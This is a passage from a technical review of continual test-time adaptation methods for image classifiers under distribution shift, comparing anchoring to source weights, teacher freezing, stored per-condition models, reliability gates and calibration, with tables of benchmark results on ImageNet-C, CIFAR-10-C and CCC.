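| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA, EMA teacher | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
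| RoTTA, EMA teacher | 82.3 | 13.2 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 79.7 | 32.9 | 39.7 | 56.6 | 21.7 |
| PETAL, EMA teacher | 56.3 | 36.8 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| PETAL, frozen teacher | 78.8 | 32.3 | 39.8 | 55.4 | 16.3 |

Freezing the teacher raises AdaContrast's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.8% to 40.4% but lowers CoTTA's from 52.8% to 35.4%. On CCC, freezing improves all four methods, and CoTTA rises from 8.3% to 26.3%. Across these streams and a second set of runs with batches of ten, accuracy fell at least a point below the unadapted model's in 21 of 40 cases with an EMA teacher and in three with a frozen one.

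CoTTA's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-C is the clearest case of a pull toward the source preventing useful adaptation. With an EMA teacher, its accuracy was 36.8% on a single pass and averaged 52.8% over 20 passes, so it kept learning from conditions it had already seen. With a frozen teacher, the figures were 31.7% and 35.4%. Sójka and colleagues call this limit a "plasticity bottleneck". CoTTA's random restoration of weights can reduce accuracy just as much. On repeated ImageNet-C, restoring 1% of the weights per update gave 24.8% accuracy, compared with 53.5% with no restoration. On CIFAR-10-C, however, the highest restoration rate they tried, 10%, worked best.

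A frozen teacher can prevent collapse without adapting well. On CCC, all four frozen-teacher methods did worse than just using batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, the frozen version of CoTTA was almost 11 points less accurate than batch statistics, so training the student did harm even with a stable teacher. However, across the four repeated benchmarks and both batch sizes, training with a frozen teacher matched or beat adjusting the normalisation statistics alone in 26 of 32 cases. At batch size 64, RDumb had the best average over all five streams, at 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best frozen-teacher method.

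### Counting what the adapted model gets wrong

Sójka and colleagues checked whether errors were building up by measuring the negative flip rate, the share of target images that the source model classifies correctly but the adapted model gets wrong. Suppose the source model classifies 18 of 100 images correctly. If the adapted model gets 3 of those 18 wrong but corrects 20 others, its accuracy is 35% and its negative flip rate is 3%.

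The rate can therefore rise while accuracy is still rising, which makes it useful as an early warning in experiments. It showed no upward trend on any benchmark with frozen teachers, but rose in most experiments with EMA teachers. For CoTTA, it rose steadily even on the repeated streams where CoTTA was the most accurate method.

However, an operator can't compute the rate without true labels. The rate also can't exceed the source model's accuracy, so it stays low on a stream like hard CCC, where the source model is almost always wrong. And because it covers only target images, it doesn't measure forgetting on the source data.

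Sójka and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the features of 150 sample images, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which those features vary. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while a 90/10 split gives 1.4. At batch size 64, six EMA runs on the repeated streams fell below the unadapted model. Effective rank dropped sharply in four of them, by half in one case, but stayed high with frozen teachers. Low rank could be a sign of lost learning capacity, but it could also result from training on wrong labels that merge the classes, so it doesn't show which kind of loss occurred.

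### What the best strength depends on

The pull toward the source that works best on a short stream can be too weak for a long one. Over 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA averaged 55.9% accuracy with β = 0.999, 78.3% with β = 0.9999 and 68.4% with a frozen teacher. When Sójka and colleagues extended the stream to 100 passes, accuracy with β = 0.9999 fell below that of the frozen teacher. Their appendix lists the benchmark for the longer run as CIFAR-10-C, but their main text lists it as ImageNet-C.

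CoTTA's results on ImageNet-C show the effects of length, batch size and learning rate side by side. These are accuracies in percent:

| Setting | EMA teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, batches of 64 | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| 1 pass, batches of 10 | 26.4 | 28.3 |
| 20 passes, batches of 64 | 52.8 | 35.4 |
| 20 passes, batches of 10 | 3.8 | 27.6 |
| 20 passes, batches of 64, learning rate × 10 | 4.1 | 25.7 |
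| 20 passes, batches of 64, learning rate × 50 | 0.1 | 17.3 |

Smaller batches mean more updates for the same number of images, and each update uses noisier normalisation statistics. With smaller batches, freezing gains 24 points instead of losing 17, even though the experiment lowered the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Raising the learning rate tenfold has much the same effect.

Lowering the learning rate can also provide some of the anchor's benefit. On repeated ImageNet-C, using the best learning rate raised AdaContrast with an EMA teacher from 18.8% to 36.1%, closing most of the gap to the 40.4% of the version with a frozen teacher. CoTTA was also tested on segmenting simulated driving scenes that cycled repeatedly between day and night. At its default learning rate, it scored 50.9 with an EMA teacher and 60.8 with a frozen one. At a hundredth of that rate, the scores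 were 61.5 and 61.7.

But finding the best learning rate requires labels. When Sójka and colleagues used true labels to choose a rate for each of the four repeated benchmarks, CoTTA averaged 59.5% with an EMA teacher and 53.1% with a frozen one. When they chose one rate on ImageNet-C and used it everywhere, CoTTA averaged 40.0% with the EMA teacher and 46.0% with the frozen one. Freezing the teacher therefore makes the most sense when nobody can tune the method for the data stream it will run on.

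*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that blending in source weights limits the drift caused by random errors, as the previous section's calculation did. The analysis assumes that the weights move towards the right values on average, so it doesn't cover errors that keep pushing them in the same wrong direction.

An invented example with two weights adds the cost of the pull. The first weight has to move D steps to correct for fog, and each update closes 1% of the remaining gap. The second is already right, but every update moves it one step up or down at random. The method then blends a share α of the source values into both. The table gives the expected sum of the two squared errors:

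| Source share α | D = 30, 1,000 updates | D = 30, 100,000 updates | D = 300, 1,000 updates | D = 300, 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 906 | 4,999 | 915 | 5,008 |
| 0.001 | 439 | 507 | 1,177 | 1,244 |
| 0.01 | 277 | 277 | 22,776 | 22,776 |
| 0.1 | 762 | 762 | 75,755 | 75,755 |

For the small shift, α = 0.01 is best on both the short and the long stream. For the large shift, that pull is far too strong, and the best α is 0.0001 on the short stream and 0.001 on the long one. A stronger pull is also better when the updates are noisier. If the random steps had ten times the variance, the best α for the large shift on the short stream would rise from 0.0001 to 0.001.

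The experiments give weaker evidence about the size of the shift. Freezing CoTTA's teacher hurt performance on ImageNet-C, where the source model does badly, and helped on CIFAR-10-C and DomainNet-126, where it does much better. This fits the example, since a larger shift requires more movement. But freezing also helped on CCC, where the source model does about as badly as on ImageNet-C. CCC is a much longer stream, so length may matter more there than the size of the shift.

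A compromise is to let the teacher learn for a while and then freeze it, though this adds another setting to choose without labels: when to freeze. When Sójka and colleagues froze CoTTA's teacher after the first of 20 passes, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 45.0%, recovering more than half of the 17 points lost by freezing it from the start. On DomainNet-126, the same delay lowered accuracy by almost seven points because the teacher picked up errors before it was frozen.

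### Separate modules for stability and plasticity

A single set of weights has to use the same compromise between stability and adaptation for everything. DASP, a method by He and colleagues for video with sound, divides the work between modules. Audio and video each have a small stable module, meant for changes that help in all conditions, and a larger plastic module that adapts to the current shift.

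The method first has to find out which input has shifted. Entropy is a poor guide, because a model that relies mainly on sound can remain more confident about corrupted sound than about clean video. He and colleagues instead measure how strongly the entries of each input's features are correlated across a batch:

R = average of C_ij² over all pairs i ≠ j

where C_ij is the correlation between entries i and j. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, R would be 0.25. Corruption raises R, so DASP treats an input as shifted if its R exceeds the other's by at least 0.05.

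For shifted inputs, DASP applies both its stable and plastic modules but trains only the plastic one. For other inputs, it bypasses the plastic module and trains the stable one, penalizing KL divergence from the source model's predictions.

On a benchmark of human actions with 15 video corruptions, DASP averaged 65.2% when it restarted for each corruption and 65.3% when it ran continually, carrying its changes from one corruption to the next. Without restarts, TSA, an earlier method for video with sound, fell from 63.8% to 62.4%, and Tent fell from 59.4% to 41.8%.

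Most of DASP's benefit comes from choosing the right module to train. Its accuracy on this benchmark averaged 68.4% over three kinds of stream, compared with 63.9% for the unadapted model. Removing the stable modules lowered the average to 67.4%, and removing the plastic ones lowered it to 66.0%. With both kinds of module but no rule for when to train each, accuracy fell to 62.5%, below the unadapted model, and reversing the rule gave 61.9%.

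The rule depends on comparing two inputs, so a system with a camera but no microphone couldn't use it. It could also fail if bad weather affected both inputs equally, because neither R would stand out and DASP would train the stable modules on shifted data. The tests corrupted only one input at a time. They were also short, with at most 21 corruptions in sequence, so they provide little evidence of how errors accumulate over a stream as long as CCC.

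### A stored model for each condition

DASP has only one plastic module per input, so learning to handle night can overwrite what it learned in fog. ReservoirTTA stores a separate set of adapted weights for each condition and reloads it when the condition returns. It can be added to existing methods and stores only the weights they update.

ReservoirTTA recognises conditions by the style of each batch, which it measures by how much each channel varies in the early layers of a fixed, separate image network. If a batch's style is far from those of all known conditions, the method starts a new set of weights by copying the stored set that gives the most confident and varied predictions. Otherwise, it updates only the set for the closest condition. To make predictions, it averages the stored sets, emphasising those whose conditions resemble the current batch.

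Vray and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. These are the error rates in percent on the first and last visits:

| Host method | Alone, visit 1 | Alone, visit 20 | With ReservoirTTA, visit 1 | With ReservoirTTA, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 62.6 | 99.5 | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| ETA | 60.0 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 53.1 |
| EATA | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| ROID | 56.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 52.1 |

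The stored sets give almost no advantage on the first visit, when there is nothing to reuse, but by the twentieth they lower EATA's error rate by about five percentage points. On their own, EATA and ROID are stable but improve little from visit to visit. Separating the conditions lets them continue learning.

Part of the gain may come from giving each stored set fewer updates. With 15 corruptions, each set gets roughly a fifteenth of the updates, so errors take longer to accumulate. Errors can still accumulate, as on CIFAR-100-C, where the error rate of Tent with ReservoirTTA rose from 38.1% on the first visit to 44.0% on the twentieth. Vray and colleagues therefore recommend combining the stored sets with host methods that filter out unreliable images and anchor their weights.

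The division also works less well when conditions have no clear boundaries. On CCC, where corruptions fade into one another, ReservoirTTA lowered EATA's error rate only from 60.3% to 58.8% and increased running time by about 30%. The operator has to limit the number of sets of weights it stores. On CIFAR-100-C, the error rate stopped improving at a limit of about 16, which is enough for the 15 corruptions and the source condition. A roadside camera's operator wouldn't know the number of conditions in advance, and too low a limit would force different conditions to share a set of weights.

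## When the source model is a poor guide: adjusting the pull during use

Every pull towards the source assumes that the source model is still useful on the new data. A weight anchor assumes that good weights for fog lie close to the source weights. A prediction penalty assumes that the source model's predictions on foggy images are informative. Feature matching assumes that features like those of the daylight images would still separate the classes.

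The second assumption is weakest on Hard CCC, where the unadapted ResNet-50 classifies only about 1.3% of images correctly, so a prediction penalty mostly preserves mistakes (see the second section).

The source weights can still be a good place to restart from when the source network's predictions are almost always wrong. The 1.3% accuracy comes from a network that normalises heavily corrupted images with statistics from clean ones. In tests by Lim and colleagues, restoring the source weights at regular intervals helped ROID on hard CCC.

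### A gate that follows the source's entropy

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring*, published in May 2026, uses the term "blind anchoring" for pulling at full strength towards a source that has failed. Its method, RMemSafe, extends ROID with a gate that weakens the pull when the source model is undecided. For each batch, it runs a frozen copy of the source model and computes

R = 1 − H_source / log C

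where H_source is the entropy of the source model's predictions and C is the number of classes. A completely certain source gives R = 1, and one that rates all classes equally gives R = 0. With 1,000 classes, an even split between two of them gives 0.90, and an even split between 166 gives 0.26.

The gate scales every term in the loss that uses the source. The first is a weight anchor:

2R (1 + 2H + D) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

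Here H is the adapted model's entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the adapted and source models' predictions. The anchor therefore tightens when the adapted model is uncertain or disagrees with the source, and R limits the effect of that disagreement.

The gate also controls a filter on ROID's two self-training losses, one of which sharpens predictions while the other makes them consistent across altered copies of an image. RMemSafe multiplies both losses by

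w = R (0.5 + 0.5 cos) + (1 − R)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two models' predictions. If the similarity is 0.2, a fully trusted source cuts the losses to 60% of their strength. With R = 0.26, they keep 90%.

If R reached zero, the anchor would vanish and w would be 1. The loss would then contain only ROID's self-training and a small penalty that keeps each batch's average prediction close to the running average of past batches. Neither term depends on the source. RMemSafe also makes two changes that don't depend on the gate. It takes smaller steps when the adapted model is uncertain, and it combines the predictions for each image and its mirror image, giving the mirror image more weight when the prediction for the original is uncertain.

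In practice, the gate never closed. On one run of hard CCC, R stayed between 0.18 and 0.37 and averaged 0.26, which cut the anchor's base strength from 2 to 0.53. The rest of the formula partly reverses that cut. D was roughly 0.4 on this run, so if H were 0.5, the full strength would be about 1.3.

### Checking the account of ROID

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* describes ROID as applying a squared penalty with a fixed strength of 2. The ROID paper by Marsden and colleagues describes no such penalty, and the method's anchor is the 1% blend of source weights described earlier. The reduction in penalty strength from 2 to 0.53 therefore compares RMemSafe with an ungated version of itself rather than with ROID.

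The two kinds of pull can still be compared by how much of a weight's displacement they remove per update. If a weight has moved a distance d from its source value, a penalty of 2d² has a slope of 4d. Multiplying that by RMemSafe's learning rate of 0.00025 gives a step of 0.1% of d. With a steady slope, RMemSafe's momentum of 0.9 makes the step about ten times larger, so the penalty removes about 1% of the displacement per update, roughly the same as ROID's blend.

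RMemSafe probably keeps that blend too, because the settings it inherits from ROID include "slow source ensembling" with a momentum of 0.99. If so, closing the gate would remove only one of two similar pulls toward the source. The proof that the method becomes independent of a failed source covers the loss, but not the blend or the resets to source weights that RMemSafe borrows from ASR.

### Where the improvement comes from

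*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* reran all its competitors on the same data. These are the error rates on CCC, in percent:

| Method | ResNet-50, easy | ResNet-50, medium | ResNet-50, hard | ViT, easy | ViT, medium | ViT, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 62.83 | 74.35 | 98.67 | 41.72 | 51.44 | 86.58 |
| ROID | 47.61 | 54.24 | 86.07 | 36.56 | 42.69 | 75.98 |
| ROID with timed resets | 47.78 | 54.52 | 86.77 | 36.80 | 43.06 | 76.50 |
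| ROID with ASR | 46.46 | 52.80 | 84.56 | 36.47 | 41.72 | 84.04 |
| RMemSafe without resets | 46.80 | 53.73 | 86.60 | 37.37 | 43.86 | 76.36 |
| RMemSafe with ASR | 45.27 | 51.62 | 83.81 | 35.97 | 41.66 | 83.18 |

RMemSafe with ASR's resets has the lowest error in five of these six columns and on three other benchmarks. With the ResNet-50, it beats ROID with ASR on all 27 sequences, by an average of 1.05 points over the three levels.

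However, almost none of RMemSafe's accuracy gain over ROID with ASR comes from the gated terms. In an ablation that added RMemSafe's parts to ROID with ASR one at a time, the gated anchor changed average accuracy by less than 0.01 points, the agreement filter added 0.04, the smaller steps under uncertainty added 0.11, and the mirror images added 0.89. Any classifier can average its predictions over mirror images, so a fairer test of the gate would let ROID use them too. A direct test would also run the same anchor with R fixed at 1, which none of the ablations does.

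The results without resets are even less favourable. If the gate protects against a failing source, RMemSafe's advantage over ROID should be largest on hard CCC. But with the ResNet-50, RMemSafe is 0.8 points better than ROID on the easy version, 0.5 better on the medium one and 0.5 worse on the hard one. Without resets, it does worse than ROID on seven of the nine benchmarks, even with the mirror images.

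Varying the anchor's strength λ by a factor of 16 changed the error on hard CCC by at most 0.21 points. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* attributes this to its gate, which multiplies every λ by about 0.26. But the largest λ is still 16 times the smallest after that scaling. More likely, this anchor has little effect on these streams, with or without a gate.

### Do resets to a weak source do harm?

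Plain ROID has an error rate of 75.98% with the vision transformer on hard CCC, lower than that of every method that uses resets. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* attributes the resets' higher error to returning the model to a degraded source. But the transformer's source model is right on 13.4% of these images, about ten times as often as the ResNet-50's, and the ASR resets helped the ResNet-50. The paper acknowledges that source quality alone can't explain the pattern. Results vary so much across the nine sequences that the 7.2-point gap between ROID and RMemSafe with ASR narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

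Lim and colleagues found the reverse order with the same kind of transformer:

| Accuracy on hard CCC, ViT | ROID | With timed resets | With ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* | 24.0% | 23.5% | 16.0% |
| Lim and colleagues | 14.3% | 25.7% | 28.1% |

The length of the streams may explain this. Lim and colleagues ran CCC for more than 100,000 batches, long enough for ROID's accuracy to fall slightly below the unadapted model's. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* reports sequences of 50,000 images, or 782 batches of 64, though it records R over 3,128 batches on one run. Either length gave errors far less time to build up, so resets had less error to correct and still erased useful learning.

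The paper attributes its differences from Lim and colleagues' results on hard CCC to the way it stored the images, which it says raised every method's error rate by about seven points. That is true of the methods with ASR, but not of plain ROID. The paper gives Lim and colleagues' error rate for plain ROID as about 79%, but their table implies 87.5%, slightly worse than the 86.07% in the paper's own test. A constant offset would not reduce ASR's benefit to ROID with a ResNet-50 from almost ten points to 1.5, but a difference in stream length could.

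RMemSafe can also use R to block resets. Allowing resets only when R was at least 0.40 cut the transformer's error on hard CCC from 83.2% to 76.4%, almost exactly its error without any resets. A threshold of 0.30 gave 81.9%. An operator would have to choose the threshold without seeing these error rates. On streams as long as Lim and colleagues', blocking resets could also do more harm than good.

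### Damaged sources and confidently wrong ones

A separate experiment varied the quality of the source directly. The experimenters added random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network until its accuracy on clean images fell to about 75%, 31% or 10%. They then adapted each damaged network to twenty passes through CIFAR-10-C, in shuffled and in class-correlated order. These are the error rates, in percent:

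| Target source accuracy | ROID with ASR, shuffled | RMemSafe with ASR, shuffled | ROID with ASR, correlated | RMemSafe with ASR, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.85 | 17.09 | 77.43 | 77.72 |
| 30% | 19.93 | 18.81 | 79.47 | 79.06 |
| 12% | 27.32 | 25.80 | 84.23 | 83.41 |

Averaged over both orders, ROID's error rises by 12.92 points for each full unit of lost source accuracy, and RMemSafe's by 11.43. Over the tested range, ROID's error rose by 8.1 points and RMemSafe's by 7.2.

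The gate can't explain much of that 0.9-point difference, because it barely changed. As the source got worse, R fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on shuffled streams and from 0.77 to 0.74 on correlated ones. The mirror images may explain some of the difference, since RMemSafe relies on them more when its predictions are uncertain. The paper splits the slopes into an anchored part and a remainder. It reports that these reproduce the observed 11.43, but they had to, because it calculated them from the two observed slopes.

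R also followed the order of the stream more closely than the quality of the source. Every shuffled run had an R above 0.80 and an error below 30%, and every correlated run had an R below 0.80 and an error above 75%. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* presents this separation as support for the gate. But a frozen network's average entropy shouldn't depend on the order of the images unless the network normalises them with batch statistics, in which case R would partly measure how mixed the batches were.

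Entropy can't be used to detect a source model that is confident but wrong. To test this, the experimenters shuffled the class labels of the source model's outputs, so that a confident "car" might become a confident "tree". The entropy, and therefore R, stayed the same. With the ResNet-50, RMemSafe's advantage over ROID with ASR shrank to 0.17 points. With the transformer, RMemSafe did worse than ROID with ASR by 1.14 points on average and by 2.0 on medium CCC. These tests used only three sequences per level, but they suggest that the source-dependent terms do harm when the gate fails to close.

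### Tightening the pull as features drift

Hoang and colleagues, whose analysis of collapse the first section described, adjust the pull in the opposite direction. Their method, PeTTA, tightens it as the features move away from the source. For each class, it compares a running mean m_c of the features that the model assigns to that class with the stored source mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c:

γ_c = 1 − exp(−(m_c − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (m_c − μ_c))

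It averages this over the classes predicted in the current batch to get γ. It then sets the strength of its weight penalty to 10γ in the CIFAR and ImageNet-C tests, and moves the teacher towards the student at a rate of 0.001(1 − γ).

| Squared feature distance | γ | Penalty strength | Teacher's update rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 6.3 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.00005 |

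DESA-TTA also tightens its anchor as the model drifts, but it measures drift in the weights. PeTTA measures it in the features, which depend on the images as well. When fog appears, the features move even if the weights haven't changed from their source values. PeTTA then tightens the penalty and slows the teacher when the model most needs to adapt. Hoang and colleagues expect adaptation to bring the features back towards the source, in which case a persistent gap would indicate a damaged model. But if adaptation never closes the gap, PeTTA's rule can't distinguish damage from a severe shift.

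PeTTA also trains the model to reproduce the source model's predictions, at a fixed strength. Hoang and colleagues justify staying close to the source by describing it as "always well-behaved". Their ablation shows how much this prediction loss contributes. These are error rates in percent, averaged over twenty passes through class-correlated streams:

| Version of PeTTA | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
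|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty or prediction loss | 42.6 | 93.4 |
| Fixed weight penalty | 42.0 | 92.9 |
| Prediction loss only | 25.4 | 68.1 |
| Adaptive penalty and update rate | 23.9 | 75.7 |
| Adaptive penalty and prediction loss | 26.2 | 62.0 |
| All three | 22.8 | 60.5 |

On ImageNet-C, the prediction loss alone lowers the error by 25 points, even though the source model gets 82% of the images wrong. The 18% it classifies correctly may be enough to keep the classes apart. The adaptive parts lower the error by another 7.6 points. No version combines the prediction loss with a fixed penalty, so it isn't clear how much of this further drop comes from adjusting the penalty's strength and how much from having a penalty at all.

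PeTTA is stable, but its accuracy on hard CCC is low. In Lim and colleagues' tests, it reached 6.0%, better than the source model's 1.3% but less than half of ROID's 12.5%. Adding ASR's resets raised it only to 7.3%, so accumulated errors were probably not the main problem. The loss that preserves the source's predictions may have contributed, although PeTTA also differs from ROID in its normalisation and its slow teacher.

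ASR instead uses disagreement with the source to set the strength of its recovery penalty. It multiplies the penalty by φ², where φ is the share of images on which the source and adapted models predict different classes. The penalty has a quarter of its full strength at 50% disagreement and 81% at 90% disagreement. The more the adapted model disagrees with the source, the more it relies on what it learned earlier in the target stream. Lim and colleagues found that replacing the variable strength with a constant lowered average accuracy on CCC from 38.3% to 37.9%.

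### Choosing how much of the stream to remember

Zhang, Xie and colleagues, in *Test-time Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments via Adaptive Representation Alignment*, keep the source as a fixed target and adjust how much of the stream the model learns from. Their method, Ada-ReAlign, uses the squared-difference form of overall matching described earlier. One small batch gives a noisy estimate of the feature statistics, while a long history gives a steadier one but may mix data from different conditions, such as fog and last night's darkness.

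Ada-ReAlign therefore trains several copies of the model at once. The first copy restarts from the source weights every round, the second every two rounds, the third every four, and so on. Another algorithm averages the copies' features, giving more weight to copies whose recent alignment loss has been lower than the average. About 11 copies were enough in the experiments, and each had its own normalisation scales and shifts. The method then adjusts the classifier head by entropy minimisation, with a penalty for moving away from its original weights.

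The weighting roughly matches the restart interval to how often the condition changes. When the condition changed every 64 rounds, the copy that restarted every 64 rounds received the largest weight, 22%. On CIFAR-10-C, with batches of ten images and a new corruption every ten rounds, Ada-ReAlign had an error rate of 21.1%, compared with 24.9% for SAR and 32.7% for the unadapted model. Its lead over SAR was much smaller when only the severity changed, and it took about five times as long per round.

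A test on wildlife-camera photographs more closely resembles the roadside camera case. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the source model on the earliest tenth of the images and adapted it to the rest in order. Its error rate fell from 47.2% to 23.6%, compared with 27.3% for TTAC's cluster matching.

They also prove a bound on how far the method falls behind the best possible sequence of models. Over T rounds, the total excess loss grows no faster than

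T^(2/3) V^(1/3)

where V adds up how much the loss function changes from each round to the next. If V stays constant while the stream becomes 1,000 times longer, the bound on the average excess falls to a tenth. If conditions keep changing at the same pace, V grows in proportion to T and the average bound doesn't fall at all. The proof also assumes convex models, which ordinary deep networks are not.

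More importantly, the bound applies to the alignment loss, not the classification error. If the test data contains only cars for ten minutes, the copy with the lowest alignment loss may be the one that has distorted the car features most. Ada-ReAlign can discard an outdated memory, but it cannot detect when the source statistics have become a bad target.

### Can confidence decide when to correct the source?

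Correcting the source model's prediction for an image may help or hurt, and most methods use the model's confidence to judge which. *Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the source model's confidence alone can't settle this, because the same source output can be more or less likely to be right depending on what came earlier in the stream.

Suppose the source model predicts 60% car and 40% truck. Such a prediction might be right 70% of the time in daylight but only 30% of the time in fog that hides the shape of trucks. A rule that estimates accuracy from the 60/40 output alone must return the same estimate in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

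The premise is easy to accept for changing weather, but the conclusion is limited. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that confidence can still be informative. The histories must also differ enough to change the decision, because a rule that keeps predictions with a 70% chance of being right would also keep those with an 80% chance. The argument applies to RMemSafe's gate, which uses only the source model's outputs, although averaging over a batch gives the gate a little more context than a single image would.

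The next step concerns the value of history. If a method knew the exact class probabilities q given the image and everything seen so far, using them could never increase the expected loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A real method has only an estimate q̂. Replacing the source prediction s with q̂ changes the expected loss by

gain = KL(q ‖ s) − KL(q ‖ q̂)

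so the correction helps only if q̂ is closer to q than s is. In the 60/40 example, suppose history suggests 40% car and 60% truck. If the true probabilities are 30% and 70%, the gain is 0.16. If the source's 60/40 was exactly right, the same correction has a gain of −0.08. Disagreement between s and q̂ is equally large in both cases, so it can't decide the matter either.

Since q is unknown, their method, GAIN, needs a stand-in. It models each class as a Gaussian cluster around a centre that combines the classifier row for that class, counted as three images, with the features of past target images. Distances to these centres give the proposed correction q̂. A second calculation widens the clusters whose centres rest on little evidence, and GAIN uses the resulting probabilities in place of q. It then blends the two predictions,

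p(c) ∝ s(c)^(1−λ) q̂(c)^λ

and chooses the λ between 0 and 1 with the lowest expected loss under the stand-in. The network itself never changes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones, using the same class centres and a vision transformer on continual ImageNet-C:

| How the method sets λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always 0 (source prediction) | 44.2% |
| Always 1 (full correction) | 58.6% |
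| Always 0.5 | 59.7% |
| Source entropy | 58.9% |
| Disagreement between s and q̂ | 58.9% |
| Estimated gain | 61.9% |

Setting λ from entropy or disagreement did worse than fixing it at 0.5, which supports the argument, though other ways of computing λ from them might do better.

The estimated gain can miss errors in the class centres, because the proposal and its evaluator share the same centres and differ only in how they treat small amounts of evidence. As a class collects more images, the two converge and the rule tends towards full correction. If many trucks mislabelled as cars have moved the car centre, both calculations will be wrong in the same way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate holds only under their model and gives no guarantee about the true gain.

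GAIN also still depends partly on the source model's predictions. It weights each past image's contribution to the centres by the probability that the source model gave to GAIN's final choice of class, so an image with a probability of 1% has almost no influence. On a stream like hard CCC, the centres might therefore stay near the classifier rows for a long time. On the reduced-contrast images of ImageNet-C, which are a milder test, the source model got 8.6% right and GAIN, using the same frozen features, got 61.9%.

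## Judging reliability without labels

Suppose a model uses images from a depot camera to tell a delivery company's white vans from its contractors' blue ones. The fleets are the same size and the vans differ only in colour. One night the company repaints its vans blue, and the contractors repaint theirs white. The camera still records the same images in the same proportions. The features have the same means, covariances and histograms as the source features, and each one still lies in the source cluster of its predicted class. Overall and class-by-class alignment losses stay as low as they were on source data, but the model now misclassifies every van it used to classify correctly.

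A better statistic wouldn't help, because the unlabelled images look the same whether or not anyone has repainted the vans. More generally, Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that if two equally likely situations produce identical unlabelled evidence but call for different actions, any rule for choosing an action is wrong at least half the time. In their example, adapting cuts the expected error from 56% to 25% in one situation and raises it from 21% to 53% in another that looks the same. Every rule's average error is therefore at least 15 points higher than if it always chose correctly, however many unlabelled images it uses.

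### When a low alignment loss is informative

Maharana and colleagues call this kind of change concept shift, because the images stay the same while their relation to the labels changes. The covariate shift assumption rules it out, since a white van keeps its label. But the adapted network could still swap the classes, as in the earlier example of cars and pedestrians. A low class-by-class loss is good evidence only if most images of each class also end up in that class's own source cluster.

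Matching overall statistics also requires an assumption about class proportions. In the earlier two-class example, the overall mean rose from 0 to 0.8 because 90% of the images were positive, and matching it did harm. If fog had instead raised every feature by 0.8, matching the mean would have cut the error rate from 17.2% to 2.3%. The overall variance can distinguish the two cases here, because it stays at 1.25 in the fog but falls to 0.61 when the class mix changes. Jhawar and Wang also argue that richer evidence helps when it separates situations that need different actions.

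The adapted model's accuracy is at least a − d, where a is the source model's accuracy on the target images and d is the share of those images on which the two models disagree. If a is 80% and d is 10%, the adapted model is right on at least 70% of the images. An operator can measure d without labels but has to get a from somewhere else, such as labelled fog images collected before deployment. On hard CCC, a is about 1%, so the bound can't guarantee more than about 1% accuracy.

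### Confidence and calibration

Confidence would be a good substitute for labels if predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

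where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 65% confidence, of which 26 are right. The 95% bin is 15 points too confident and the 65% bin is exactly right, so ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

If adaptation then raises the two confidence levels to 99% and 85% without changing any predicted class, accuracy stays at 74% but ECE rises to 19.4 points. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolates this rise in confidence in vision-language models by examining images whose predicted class stays the same after adaptation.

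Computing ECE requires labels, and a low value doesn't imply high accuracy. A model that guesses between two equally common classes with 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

Entropy minimisation tends to make calibration worse. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, and calibration error had tripled by the end even though the corruption never changed. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that entropy minimisation lowers entropy on correct and incorrect predictions alike. Calibration can also worsen without a distribution shift. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) adapted models to clean ImageNet images. Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA kept roughly the original accuracy but tended to raise expected calibration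 error.

Source alignment should preserve calibration better, because a frozen head that receives source-like features gives source-like confidence. The evidence is limited but points that way. Bar and colleagues' method, POEM, matches the distribution of prediction entropies to the source's, and it barely changed ECE on clean ImageNet. Chung and colleagues' prototype losses made EATA less overconfident, and Sabour and colleagues also report ECE for Drift-TTA. But source-like confidence is misleading if accuracy has fallen. If the depot model had been perfect and 95% confident before the repainting, its ECE afterwards would be 95 points, because it would still be 95% confident but always wrong.

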